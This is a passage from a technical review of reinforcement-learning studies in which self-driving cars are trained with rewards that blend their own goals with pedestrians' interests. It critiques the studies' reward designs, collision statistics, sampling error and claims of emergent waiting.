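This definition is crude. An ordinary car is more than four metres long and about 1.8 metres wide, so a person could touch the front bumper without triggering the rule, while someone standing half a metre from the door would trigger it. The definition also ignores speed, so a pedestrian who brushes past a stopped car counts the same as one hit at 30 km/h.

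### What each side earns

| | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | +2 per metre towards the next waypoint | A reward for getting closer to the goal |
| Arrival | +5 at each waypoint | +50 at the goal |
| Collision | −25 | −50 |
| Waiting | +0.3 near a fast-approaching car | Nothing for stopping |
| Driving | None | Penalties for speeding near jaywalkers or occupied crosswalks, leaving the lane and pointing the wrong way |

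Aryan and colleagues don't give the sizes of the car's progress reward or its driving penalties. They left out any reward for stopping so that the car wouldn't learn to yield forever.

The car's penalty for a collision is twice the pedestrian's, whereas on a real street the pedestrian would suffer more. The pedestrian's penalty is also small compared with its reward for walking, which is 3 points a second at 1.5 metres per second. The penalty of 25 therefore equals about eight seconds of walking. In the designs compared earlier, the collision penalty equalled 80 to 600 seconds of delay. A collision here also ends the episode, so the pedestrian loses whatever it would have earned in the remaining time. Early in an episode, that loss can easily exceed the penalty.

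The waiting bonus is small, but its effect depends on how often the pedestrian receives it. Aryan and colleagues don't specify this, but such bonuses usually come at every step. In that case, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.15 metres per step and earns 0.3, the same as it would earn by standing still in front of a fast car. A slower pedestrian earns more by waiting, and even a faster one loses little because it can still cross after the car has passed. The pedestrians would therefore have had a good reason to wait even if they learned nothing about the danger of a collision.

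### One twenty-fourth each

The critic's target is half the car's reward plus half the average pedestrian reward, so the car has a weight of 1/2 and each of the twelve pedestrians has a weight of 1/24. The figures below are this report's own calculations, which apply those weights to the published rewards. Aryan and colleagues do not report these figures.

| Event | Car's part | Pedestrians' part | Change in the blend |
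|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches its goal | +25 | 0 | +25 |
| Collision, only the pedestrian who is hit loses 25 | −25 | −1.04 | −26.04 |
| Collision, all twelve pedestrians lose 25 | −25 | −12.5 | −37.5 |
| One pedestrian reaches a waypoint | 0 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| One pedestrian earns the waiting bonus once | 0 | +0.0125 | +0.0125 |

Aryan and colleagues don't specify whether only the pedestrian who is hit loses 25 or all of them do. The first reading is more natural, and under it the car's own loss makes up 96% of the blended penalty for a collision. The pedestrian's penalty would have to be 600 to match the car's.

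Blending therefore barely makes the car more careful about collisions. Under its own reward, the car gains 50 points for arriving and loses 50 for a collision, while under the blended reward it gains 25 and loses 26. Suppose the car is about to run out of time and can reach its goal only by driving through a gap between pedestrians. Ignoring the smaller rewards, it should take the gap if the chance of a collision is below 50% under its own reward, or below 49% under the blended one.

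The car's blended reward includes the waiting bonus that pedestrians receive when a fast car holds them up. When an average walker stops for a fast car, the bonus makes up for the lost progress, so the pedestrian's part of the blend doesn't fall. With a slow walker, it rises. An equal blend should lower the car's reward when it delays a pedestrian, but the bonus cancels out most of that effect. The car's penalties for speeding near jaywalkers and occupied crosswalks probably gave it a stronger reason to slow down than anything in the pedestrians' rewards.

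Ending the episode when the car arrives also stops the pedestrians from collecting reward. If they all keep walking at 1.5 metres per second, each extra step adds 0.15 to the blend. Arriving one step later loses about 0.125, because the discount factor of 0.995 takes half a percent off the 25 points for arrival. Apart from the car's own progress reward, the blend therefore gives the car hardly any incentive to arrive sooner. The trained car didn't delay, however, and ran out of time in only 8% of test episodes. Either its progress reward was large enough to prevent delay, or the blend influenced the car's policy less than the equal weights suggest.

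### The reward behind the advantages

The blend's influence depends on which reward was used to compute the advantages. Aryan and colleagues don't specify this, even in their step-by-step listing of the training algorithm.

They may have used the blended reward there too. That would fit their description of the method as the common MAPPO design, since *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* defines MAPPO for agents with a single shared reward. If so, all thirteen agents would receive the same advantage at every step. A pedestrian at the far end of town would be credited when the car reached its goal and penalized when the car hit somebody else. A pedestrian's incentive to avoid being hit would come almost entirely from the car's loss, since the pedestrian's own loss makes up about 1 of the 26 points.

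Alternatively, they may have combined each agent's own reward with the blended critic, the mismatch analysed in the previous section. The collision penalty would then shift from the agent's own value to the blended value as the collision gets further away. The table applies that analysis to this study's numbers, before discounting and assuming that only the pedestrian who is hit is penalised.

| Time from action to collision | Car's penalty | Pedestrian's penalty | Share of the pedestrian's penalty that is the car's loss |
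|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 50 | 25 | 0% |
| 1 second | 40 | 25 | 39% |
| 5 seconds | 28 | 26 | 89% |

By coincidence, the pedestrian's penalty stays nearly the same size throughout, although what it consists of changes completely. The car's penalty and its reward for arriving both nearly halve, so the trade-off between them is also much the same as without a blend.

Another drawback of this second arrangement is that a critic trained on the blend is inaccurate by design if the goal is to improve the car's own return. Schulman and colleagues warn that when λ is below 1, an inaccurate critic introduces bias, which is worse than noise because no amount of extra data removes it and learning may settle on a poor policy.

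Giving the critic separate outputs would avoid these problems. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and electricity generation, uses a version of MAPPO in which the agents share most of the critic but each has its own output. The algorithm also rescales each agent's prediction targets so agents with large rewards don't dominate the shared part. Aryan and colleagues list separate critics for pedestrians and cars as future work.

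### Goals and collisions

The researchers tested each car in 500 episodes, with the same starting conditions for every method. An episode ends at the goal, in a collision or when time runs out, so the last column is the remainder.

| Car | Reached its goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 11% | 25% | 64% |
| Constant speed, no steering | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| Full speed towards the goal | 35% | 33% | 32% |
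| The same, braking for pedestrians ahead | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning with scripted pedestrians | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Co-trained with learning pedestrians | 78% | 14% | 8% |

The first four cars are very weak baselines. Three of them ignore pedestrians, and the fourth can brake but not steer. Braking didn't reduce collisions at all, which Aryan and colleagues attribute to the lack of steering. The definition of a collision may also have contributed, since pedestrians can walk into a car that has stopped. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare their car with stronger ones that plan ahead or take risk into account.

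The useful comparison is with the fifth car, which also used reinforcement learning but trained among scripted pedestrians who never wait. Co-training raised the share of goals reached from 65% to 78% and cut the collision rate from 20% to 14%, the 30% relative reduction that Aryan and colleagues emphasise. The co-trained car still performed terribly in absolute terms, with 70 collisions in at most seven hours of driving.

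The collision rate also depends on how long the car is on the road. A car that reaches its goal quickly ends the episode and spends less time among pedestrians than one still driving after 50 seconds. The co-trained car ran out of time about half as often as the other, so part of its lower collision rate may come from shorter trips. Measuring collisions per minute or per pedestrian encountered would separate the effect of shorter trips from that of better driving.

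Only the collision figures describe how the pedestrians fared. Aryan and colleagues don't report how long pedestrians waited, how many waypoints they reached or how much reward they received. Pedestrians were less likely to be hit after co-training, but they may have spent much more time waiting at the kerb.

### What the car learned and what the pedestrians learned

In a small version of cross-play, Aryan and colleagues also tested each of the two learning cars with the scripted pedestrians, who always go, and separately with the co-trained ones.

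| | Pedestrians who always go | Co-trained pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained with scripted pedestrians | 65% goals, 20% collisions | 65% goals, 16% collisions |
| Co-trained car | 76% goals, 16% collisions | 78% goals, 14% collisions |

Replacing the older car with the co-trained one cuts collisions by 4 points if the pedestrians always go, and by 2 if they are co-trained. Replacing the always-go pedestrians with co-trained ones has the same effect, 4 points with the older car and 2 with the co-trained one. So the car and the pedestrians each account for about half of the 6-point reduction.

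The car accounts for nearly all of the increase in goals. Replacing it adds 11 or 13 points, while replacing the pedestrians adds 0 or 2. Pedestrians that waited made the simulated streets safer but did little to help the car arrive.

A manufacturer can put the co-trained car on a real street, but not the co-trained pedestrians. The left-hand column is therefore a better measure of the car's own contribution. There, the collision rate falls from 20% to 16%, a reduction of a fifth rather than 30%. Aryan and colleagues write that the 30% reduction holds even when the older car meets the co-trained pedestrians, but their table doesn't support this. In that pairing the older car collides in 16% of episodes, and switching to the co-trained car lowers the rate by only an eighth.

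The researchers describe the pedestrians' behaviour as "emergent cooperative waiting", but the pedestrians received a bonus for waiting in the same situation where the researchers observed it, while the car earned nothing for stopping. Training may well have refined the timing, and the collision penalty gave the pedestrians another reason to wait, but the experiment doesn't separate these influences from the bonus. Retraining without the bonus would test this. If pedestrians still waited for fast cars, the word "emergent" would be justified.

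*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* describes another way to teach a pedestrian caution. Its pedestrian learns alone among simulated cars that never give way to people, so that it can't learn to rely on drivers stopping. The co-trained pedestrians faced a car that was also adapting to them. Because the bonus rewarded them for giving way, the car could have learned to rely on this. The swapped pairings give little sign that it did, because the car performed almost as well with pedestrians that never waited.

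The co-trained car did better with those pedestrians than the car that had trained with them (76% of goals against 65%, and 16% collisions against 20%). This is surprising, because an agent usually does best with the partners it trained with. Perhaps the learning pedestrians chose more or less at random early in training, so they often stood still and gave the car an easier start. The critic's access to the pedestrians' hidden tendencies may also have helped, if the other car trained without it. Or one training run may have gone better by chance.

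### How far chance could explain the differences

Each collision rate comes from 500 episodes, so it would vary somewhat if the researchers repeated the test with new ones. For a rate p measured over n independent episodes,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.14 and n = 500, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, which gives a range of about 11% to 17% for the true rate. For the 20% rate, the range is about 16.5% to 23.5%.

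To compare two independently measured rates, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Applied to the collision rates above, it gives these margins:

| Comparison | Collision rates | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrians both replaced | 20% and 14% | 6 ± 4.6 |
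| Only the car replaced, pedestrians always go | 20% and 16% | 4 ± 4.8 |
| Only the pedestrians replaced, older car | 20% and 16% | 4 ± 4.8 |
| Only one side replaced, the other already co-trained | 16% and 14% | 2 ± 4.4 |

The combined effect is probably real, although it could be as small as 1 or 2 points. Neither the car's contribution nor the pedestrians' is clearly different from zero. The effect on goals is much clearer, at 13 ± 5.5 points combined and 11 ± 5.6 for the car alone.

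These margins may be too wide, because the researchers used the same 500 starting conditions for every car. If two cars tend to fail in the same episodes, comparing them episode by episode removes much of the variation due to chance. That requires the outcome of each episode, and the paper gives only totals. The benefit could also be modest here, because once two cars drive differently, the pedestrians around them react differently too, and the two episodes soon have little in common.

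Chance in training is a separate source of error, and testing for more episodes doesn't reduce it. Training involves random starting networks and random experiences, so repeating it produces a car that drives differently. Aryan and colleagues report a single result for each method and no spread between runs. The original MAPPO experiments suggest that the spread can be very large. On one difficult StarCraft map, MAPPO's median win rate over six runs was 84%, with a standard deviation of 34 points, but on many easier maps the runs barely differed.

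*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends ten independent training runs. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, three runs per method weren't enough to settle which method was better. On two tasks, the first three runs agreed closely, but the next 17 contradicted them. A single run per method can't show how much results vary between runs. The 13-point lead in goals is too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes, but it might still partly reflect a lucky training run for the car or an unlucky one for its rival.

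### The speed gap

Aryan and colleagues wanted a measure of how well the car anticipates people, not just of how often it hits them. They recorded the car's speed at every time step when a pedestrian was within a given distance, and averaged it separately for jaywalkers and crosswalk users:

speed gap = mean speed near jaywalkers − mean speed near crosswalk users

The car averaged 8.08 metres per second within three metres of jaywalkers and 5.43 within three metres of crosswalk users, a gap of 2.65. Between 3 and 12 metres, the gap was 0.8 to 1.6. The car's top speed is 8.33, so it was passing jaywalkers at almost full speed. At 8.08 metres per second, it covers three metres in less than 0.4 seconds, which leaves hardly any time to react.

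The researchers conclude that the car had slowed down in advance for people at crosswalks but hadn't anticipated the jaywalkers. This is plausible, since crosswalks are in fixed places and the car can't see who tends to jaywalk. They also found that the car took an average of 3.38 seconds to start braking after a jaywalker entered the road. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about five metres in that time, more than the width of a typical lane. But the average is hard to interpret, because a car doesn't need to brake immediately for a jaywalker who is far away.

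Location could explain part of the gap. The map's crosswalks may be near junctions, where a car slows to turn anyway, while people can jaywalk along the straight stretches where it drives fastest. A car that ignored pedestrians might then show a speed gap too. Measuring the trained car's speed at the same places with no pedestrians around would show how much of the slowing is a response to them.

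Averaging over time steps also gives extra weight to slow driving. Suppose the car passes two crosswalk users along the same six-metre stretch, once at 8 metres per second and once at 2. The fast pass lasts 0.75 seconds and the slow one 3 seconds. The average of the two passes is 5 metres per second, but the average over time steps is 3.2, because the slow pass contributes four times as many steps. The effect is larger for the group in which the car's speed varies more. If the car slows down for some crosswalk users and for hardly any jaywalkers, averaging over time steps makes the gap between the two groups look larger than averaging over encounters would.

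Closest approaches differed much less between the two groups than speeds did. In the closest 5% of encounters, the car came within 3.25 metres of jaywalkers and 3.49 metres of crosswalk users, a 24-centimetre difference that matters less to a pedestrian than the difference in speed.

Aryan and colleagues point out that anyone can compute the speed gap for any car, which is its main attraction, but they report it only for the co-trained car, so it isn't clear whether co-training made the car better or worse at anticipating jaywalkers. The gap is also hard to interpret without the two underlying speeds, because a car that drove past everyone at full speed would have a gap of zero.

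### How dangerous jaywalking was

Jaywalkers made up 13% of crossings but were involved in 62% of collisions. If the remaining collisions all involved crosswalk users, the risk per crossing was about eleven times higher for a jaywalker:

(62/13) ÷ (38/87) ≈ 10.9

The 62% is based on only about 70 collisions, so the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 51% to 73%. Jaywalking would be far more dangerous at either end of that range.

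The researchers then changed the amount of jaywalking and tested the car again.

| Share of crossings that are jaywalking | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 15% |
| 5% | 77% | 15% |
| 13% (the usual setting) | 76% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 18% |
| 50% | 64% | 28% |

They emphasise that the car copes well with up to 30% jaywalking and then deteriorates sharply. The top row is more puzzling, because the car still collided in 15% of episodes with no jaywalkers at all. If jaywalkers really accounted for 62% of collisions, and people who stopped jaywalking became as safe as other crosswalk users, eliminating jaywalking should have cut the collision rate from 14% to about 6%.

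Sampling error is too small to explain this, and Aryan and colleagues don't discuss it. The usual setting in this test produced 76% goals and 16% collisions, the same as the co-trained car achieved with pedestrians who always go. Perhaps they ran the whole test with those pedestrians, which would probably cause more collisions at crosswalks. Even so, the collision rate should have fallen much more when jaywalking went from 13% to zero. Many of the people hit while jaywalking might otherwise have been hit at a crosswalk, because the car copes badly with anyone in the road. The two results can't both be accurate measures of how much danger jaywalking adds.

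### No second blend to compare

The experiment compares co-training with training among scripted pedestrians, but doesn't compare the equal blend with other blends or with no blend. The co-trained car had different training partners from the other car, and perhaps a different critic and reward. Unlike the scripted pedestrians, the co-trained ones had a policy and a bonus that encouraged them to wait. Any benefit can therefore be attributed only to these differences combined. The same set-up with w = 0 might have done equally well or better.

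Testing other weights would take little computing time. Training used about 655 million time steps, or two years of simulated driving, but the researchers ran 512 copies of the town in parallel on one desktop graphics card, at about 558,000 steps per second, so a full run takes about 20 minutes. Ten training runs at each of five weights, from w = 0 to w = 12/13, which counts all thirteen parties equally, would take about 16 hours. Repeating everything without the waiting bonus would double that. The experiment would also need to report the pedestrians' own rewards and delays, because a weight that improves the car's results by keeping people at the kerb would otherwise look like a success.

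Aryan and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one artificial map and a fixed set of test conditions, so they don't know how the car would do on other street layouts or with more or fewer pedestrians. They haven't compared the speed gap with data from real traffic. They plan to add speed to the definition of a collision and to have people judge how realistic the scenarios are.

They also answer the objection that real pedestrians don't try to maximise a shared reward. They write that co-training is a tool for generating realistic scenarios and stress-testing cars, and that they don't claim people behave this way. They present the 14% collision rate as a relative improvement under "deliberately adversarial jaywalking", and add that a car on a real street would also need explicit safety layers.

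The defence of the shared reward is reasonable, since a test can be useful even if its pedestrians learned in an unrealistic way. The point about jaywalking is weaker, because the simulated jaywalkers crossed at random and weren't trying to cause trouble, and the car collided about as often without them.

The co-trained pedestrians make a less demanding stress test than the scripted ones because they wait when a car comes at them fast. The car trained with scripted pedestrians collided in 20% of episodes when pedestrians always went and in 16% when they had learned to wait, so the simple script exposed more of its failures. The jaywalking comes from the random draw and the hidden tendency, which a designer could also give to pedestrians who don't learn.

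## Varying the car's concern for the pedestrian by degrees

Crosato and colleagues trained ten cars with different degrees of concern for the pedestrian, which gives the comparison of weights that Aryan and colleagues' study lacks. Each car meets only one pedestrian, so nothing dilutes that pedestrian's share of the blended reward. The pedestrian follows a formula and doesn't learn.

### The reward and the simulated pedestrian

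The road is straight, 60 metres long and 6 metres wide. The car starts at up to 15 metres per second and controls only its acceleration, speeding up or braking at up to 0.3 g. Its reward is the SVO blend from the first section, in which cos φ weights the car's own reward and sin φ weights the pedestrian's.

The car's own part consists of −100 for a collision, +40 for reaching the end of the road, and a speed term of −4 that pushes it to finish quickly. Crosato and colleagues don't specify how often the −4 applies, so there is no way to express the collision penalty in seconds of delay, as with the earlier designs. The pedestrian's part is

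k × σ(distance) × pedestrian's speed towards the other side

where k is a scaling constant. The car receives this only while the pedestrian is crossing in front of it. The factor σ drops towards zero as the two get closer, because a car that stops right beside someone may endanger or frighten them.

The pedestrian's speed added up over time is the distance walked, so a complete crossing earns the car about the same reward whether the pedestrian walks quickly or slowly, apart from the effects of σ and discounting. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb contributes zero, so the car receives no penalty for making someone wait beyond missing the reward for letting them cross.

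The angles were 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, or w = 0, 0.27, 0.46, 0.63 and 0.85. At each angle, the researchers trained one car with PPO and another with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards varied actions so that the agent keeps exploring. Each policy took about 150 minutes to train.

The pedestrian decides whether to cross using a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers call motivation. At each step, the motivation keeps 80% of its old value and takes the other 20% from

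1 / (1 + e^−x), with x = 3 × time advantage − 0.3 × car's acceleration − 2.2

The time advantage is how many seconds the pedestrian would have left over if they crossed now. Once the motivation exceeds 0.3, the pedestrian heads for the other side. Simulated forces also push them away from the car, especially from the area in front of it when it is moving fast.

Suppose the car is 20 metres away at 10 metres per second, and the pedestrian has to cross only the nearest lane. The car will arrive in 2 seconds and the pedestrian needs 1.55, so the time advantage is 0.45 seconds. At constant speed the formula gives 0.30, right at the threshold. Maximum acceleration lowers this to 0.15, and maximum braking raises it to 0.51. The car can therefore discourage or encourage crossing just by changing speed. The pedestrian's willingness to accept gaps in traffic was consistent with data from two earlier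 experiments with people.

### From cutting people off to stopping early

The cars at 0° learned to use this. They sped up to keep the pedestrian from crossing, and in the example episodes the pedestrian set off only after the car had passed. At 80° the cars slowed down early so that the pedestrian would start to cross. The 40° cars behaved somewhere in between.

The average minimum distance between car and pedestrian grew with the angle, but some of the increase reflects who went first rather than greater safety. A car that drives past someone standing on the pavement may come within a few metres of them without putting them in danger, while a car that stops well back stays farther away.

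The algorithm, as well as the angle, affected how much room the car gave the pedestrian. Crosato's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning for Social-Aware Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, which retells these experiments, reports that SAC cars stopped 30% earlier than PPO cars and kept 1.5 metres further away, while PPO cars accelerated and braked more smoothly.

Crosato and colleagues tested the cars on two sets of 1,000 episodes, and none of them hit anyone. In the second set, the pedestrian crossed without regard to the car. The true collision rate could still be slightly above zero, and the second set may have been easier than it sounds. With brakes limited to 0.3 g, a car at 15 metres per second needs about 38 metres to stop, so the test probably included few pedestrians who stepped out just ahead of a fast car.

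Even the cars at 0° stopped for the pedestrian who ignored them. The researchers describe such a car as able to tell exploitable behaviour from hazardous. This is bad for pedestrians, because the car cuts off the person who watches the traffic and gives way to the one who doesn't. It rewards the assertiveness that Millard-Ball predicted. The collision counts don't show this, since they were zero at every angle.

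In an earlier experiment with finer steps, Crosato, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained nine SAC cars at angles from 0° to 80° (*Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*). The collision penalty and the arrival reward were both 30, and the pedestrian's part of the reward had no distance factor. None of these cars had a collision in its 100 test episodes either.

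The car's behaviour changed noticeably only from about 30°, or w ≈ 0.37. The rule of Durugkar and colleagues predicts such a threshold. In terms of the angle φ, the car yields when tan φ > g / L, where g is the car's gain from going first and L is the pedestrian's loss. Since tan 30° is about 0.58, the car's gain from going first in this simulation would typically have been a little over half the pedestrian's loss. The ratio varies between encounters, which would explain why behaviour kept changing gradually above 30°.

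The car at 50° (w ≈ 0.54) alternated between speeding up and slowing down, the pedestrian hesitated in response, and the two sometimes reached an impasse. Average journey times fell again above 60°, presumably because the crossing finishes sooner when the car clearly gives way. The hesitation at 50° fits the earlier finding that near-equal weights leave open who should go first, although it comes from one trained car. A designer who picks a middling weight as a safe compromise could end up with a car that pedestrians find harder to predict than either extreme. The most altruistic cars, however, also slowed down for people who weren't crossing.

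### The training failure

When Crosato and colleagues first trained cars with the new pedestrian model, every car drove aggressively, even at angles close to 90°, where the reward put almost no weight on the car's own journey.

The cause was the pedestrian's caution. The car earns the pedestrian's part of the reward only when somebody crosses in front of it, and this pedestrian seldom crossed unless the car slowed down. Braking briefly during random exploration wasn't enough, because the motivation keeps most of its old value from one step to the next. The car would have had to brake for a while, losing some of its own reward, before discovering that braking could increase its total reward. It almost never braked for that long, so it learned only from its own part of the reward.

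The researchers fixed this by splitting training in two. In the first half, the car met a reckless pedestrian who always crossed, so it had to learn to brake and received the pedestrian's reward when it did. In the second half, they switched to the cautious pedestrian. By then the car had already learned to slow down, and doing so earned more reward for cars with higher angles.

A weight can only affect rewards that the car experiences. Without the two-stage fix, the researchers might have concluded that concern for pedestrians has no effect on driving. Co-training could cause the same problem if the pedestrians learn early on to wait for the car, as Aryan and colleagues' waiting bonus encouraged them to, because the car would then have little chance to learn the value of yielding.

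Penalizing the car for the pedestrian's waiting time would give it a signal even when nobody crosses, but the car could also shorten the wait by driving past faster. Rewarding only crossings in front of the car avoids this problem but makes the reward hard to discover.

### A collision penalty that shrinks as concern grows

The formula has the flaw that the car's penalty for hitting the pedestrian falls as its concern for the pedestrian rises. This happens because the collision penalty belongs to the car's own part of the reward, which is multiplied by cos φ.

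| Angle | w | Collision penalty after weighting | Arrival reward after weighting | Multiplier on the pedestrian's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.27 | 94 | 38 | 0.34 |
| 40° | 0.46 | 77 | 31 | 0.64 |
| 60° | 0.63 | 50 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 80° | 0.85 | 17 | 7 | 0.98 |

The balance between arriving and colliding stays the same, because both shrink together. What changes is the balance between the pedestrian's progress and the pedestrian's safety. Suppose the car can tempt someone to cross through a tight gap, which adds 10 to the pedestrian's part and 5 percentage points to the chance of a collision. Ignoring all other rewards, the car should do it if

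sin φ × 10 > cos φ × 0.05 × 100, that is, if tan φ > 0.5

or above about 27°. The car at 20° would refuse. The one at 80° would gain 9.8 at an expected cost of 0.9. At 90° there would be no penalty for hitting the pedestrian at all, only the loss of whatever distance they still had to walk.

None of this caused a collision in the tests. The distance factor makes crossings close to the bumper nearly worthless, and a car that stops early rarely gets near anyone. At high angles, these two effects seem to provide most of the pedestrian's protection, and the penalty adds little. The 2021 design had no distance factor, and its penalty of 30 shrank to about 5 at 80°.

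The remedy is to put the pedestrian's injury in the pedestrian's part. With the five-to-one ratio from the crossing game, a collision would cost the pedestrian 500 and the car

100 cos φ + 500 sin φ

The car's blended penalty rises from 100 at 0° to 398 at 40° and 510 at 80°, so a car that cares more about the pedestrian would also drive more carefully. A penalty outside the blend also works, because it is the same at every angle. Wang and colleagues, for example, deduct 30 points when a car fails to yield at a zebra crossing.

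*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a system for generating varied traffic scenes, uses separate weights for self and others instead of one angle. The paper argues that one angle can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about themselves and little about others, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. Separate weights would also let a designer raise the car's concern for the pedestrian without lowering its own aversion to a crash.

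The second objection in *SocialDriveGen* is that drivers usually can't know where others are trying to go, so they can realistically be concerned only with other people's safety and comfort. By that standard, Crosato and colleagues' design is nearly the reverse of what it should be, since the pedestrian's part of the reward is about progress towards a goal and only the distance factor represents safety. But the objection is weaker for pedestrians than for other drivers, because somebody standing at the kerb and facing the road has a fairly obvious goal.

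### A pedestrian who hurries for the car

The pedestrian can also be concerned for the car. In *Diversity in Action*, Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020) simulated a pedestrian at a zebra crossing and a car that waits for the pedestrian to cross. Each has its own reward for keeping to its path, holding a comfortable speed and approaching its goal. The car's reward has an additional term that governs how it behaves around the pedestrian.

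In one version the pedestrian considers only their own reward. In the other they also receive the car's full reward for approaching its goal, which amounts to giving that term equal weight (w = 1/2). The rest of the car's reward is not shared. The researchers argue that sharing all of it would make it harder to design rewards that match real behaviour.

The researchers' main contribution is a method for general-sum inverse optimal control, which infers the rewards that would explain people's movements and allows each person a different reward. It assumes that people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. On artificial data, it recovered the rewards the researchers had put in. For the zebra crossing, they chose the rewards and used the method to compute the resulting behaviour over 12 time steps.

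The pedestrian whose reward included the car's progress walked faster at the start to make room for the car. Aryan and colleagues also trained pedestrians on a blend that included the car's reward, but theirs learned to wait. The difference may depend on who already has priority. A pedestrian helps the car most by crossing quickly if the car is going to stop anyway, but by staying on the pavement if it might not stop.

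Hurrying is the smaller sacrifice, because the pedestrian still goes first. But the car saves time through the pedestrian's effort, and some people can't hurry. A car co-trained with such pedestrians might also learn to drive as if everyone will speed up. Muench and colleagues ran a single simulated scene and left real traffic data for later work, so their result illustrates what such a reward can do but doesn't establish how considerate pedestrians behave in real traffic.

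### Other traffic and a learning pedestrian

Crosato's later work uses an intersection without signals, with one pedestrian and several other cars that follow a fixed rule. The pedestrian also learns, but it and the self-driving car take turns. The first pedestrian is rule-based and crosses when traffic on both sides is more than four seconds away. Level-1 policies learn against rule-based opponents, and level-2 policies learn against the finished level-1 policies. With this method, called level-k training, each learner faces opponents whose policies don't change, but the pedestrian never learns to respond to the final car. Both sides have policies at nine angles from 0° to 80°, and the opponent's angle is drawn at random in each episode.

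The new reward adds up the rewards of everyone nearby, each divided by their distance from the car. It includes a collision penalty for the others as well as their speed, which partly repairs the earlier flaw. A collision costs the car 2 in its own part. If it costs the pedestrian 2 as well, and their centres are two metres apart at impact, the total at 80° is

2 cos 80° + (2/2) sin 80° ≈ 1.3

compared with 2 at 0°. If they are one metre apart it is 2.3. The pedestrian's penalty therefore roughly replaces what the angle takes away, but a very caring car still has about the same incentive to avoid hitting someone as a selfish one.

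Crosato also had to add a penalty for exceeding the 40-second time limit, because otherwise the car could stand still and collect reward as others went past. The table gives results for the level-2 cars on the two manoeuvres they had trained on.

| Angle | w | Collided | Reached its goal | Ran out of time | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 9.1 s |
| 10° | 0.15 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 5.7 s |
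| 20° | 0.27 | 9% | 88% | 3% | 12.2 s |
| 40° | 0.46 | 9% | 91% | 0% | 12.6 s |
| 50° | 0.54 | 9% | 91% | 0% | 15.3 s |
| 60° | 0.63 | 10% | 84% | 6% | 18.1 s |
| 80° | 0.85 | 12% | 62% | 26% | 30.0 s |

The cars did best at 40° and 50°, where their own reward and the pedestrian's had close to equal weight. On a manoeuvre they hadn't practised, they collided more often at every angle, but the collision rate was again lowest at 50°, at 12%. Crosato concludes that some concern for others improves the car's own performance and that too much leaves it stuck.

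The first half of that conclusion has weaker support than the second. The rise in timeouts at high angles is large and has an obvious cause. The drop in collisions from 15% to 9% is about the same size as the rise from 15% to 20% between 0° and 10°, and it's hard to see why a little concern should make a car more dangerous. With only one trained car per angle, luck in training could explain much of both changes. The collision column also combines crashes into other cars with crashes into the pedestrian, so it doesn't show whether the pedestrian was any safer.

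The nominal weights are misleading here too. The car's own speed has a multiplier of 0.05, while another road user's speed has a multiplier of 1 divided by their distance in metres. The two count equally when

tan φ = 0.05 × distance

The split is equal at 27° for a pedestrian ten metres away and at 14° for one five metres away. The car at 50° was therefore far from an equal split with anyone close to it, and would be further from one with several road users nearby. These results are not evidence for w = 1/2.

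Crosato reports that other cars got through the intersection at a rate up to about 30% higher with the social reward, but gives no matching figure for the pedestrian's waiting time. Because the collision rate never reached zero, Crosato recommends adding a separate safety layer before putting such a car on the road.

### Trials with people and newer designs

The thesis also describes a virtual-reality street in which one person walks with a headset while another drives with a steering wheel and pedals. Sixteen pairs produced 480 usable encounters, and the pedestrian crossed in 242 of them. A neural network trained on the recordings predicted pedestrians' positions over the next 2.4 seconds with an average error of 0.17 metres. *A Virtual Reality Framework for Human-Driver Interaction Research* (Crosato, Wei and colleagues, 2024) later presented the set-up as a safe way to collect such data.

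All the drivers were human. Crosato planned to put the trained cars into this street but left that for future work, so the thesis has no evidence of how people respond to a 20° car or an 80° one. This gap matters because the cars learned to exploit the fixed formula by which the simulated pedestrian reacts to braking and acceleration. Real people react in different ways, and they might also learn over repeated encounters which cars give way.

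*Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments* (Dang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) varies how much attention a car pays to each pedestrian. The car is trained to drive among several pedestrians in a shared space such as a square or campus. It predicts each pedestrian's speed and compares the prediction with what happens. A large error means that the person is hard to predict. The car's network combines this uncertainty with physical risk to decide how strongly each pedestrian should influence its decisions. The simulated pedestrians use the same combined measure to adjust how they walk. This could help with the dilution that comes from averaging over a crowd, because the person most at risk gets the most attention. But more attention doesn't necessarily mean more concern, since a car can use what it notices about a pedestrian to cut them off,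 as the 0° cars did.

Yang and colleagues trained two PPO agents with different rewards in the crossing game they had used with human players. Each agent could play the pedestrian or the vehicle. The first learned from its own score and a few related terms. The second also received a small reward for raising the two players' expected combined score, and a small penalty when the outcome stayed uncertain for too long or when the players' social value angles didn't sum to 90°. The predicted chance of a collision settled at about 15% for the first agent and 5% for the second. In a tournament among ten policies, the second agent had the highest individual score and the highest combined score.

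The researchers credit the added social terms, but they also tuned each agent's settings separately, which changed other parts of the reward. The second agent had twice the penalty for predicted collision risk (0.030 against 0.015) and a smaller reward for moving forward (0.025 against 0.035). Those two changes alone would make an agent more careful.

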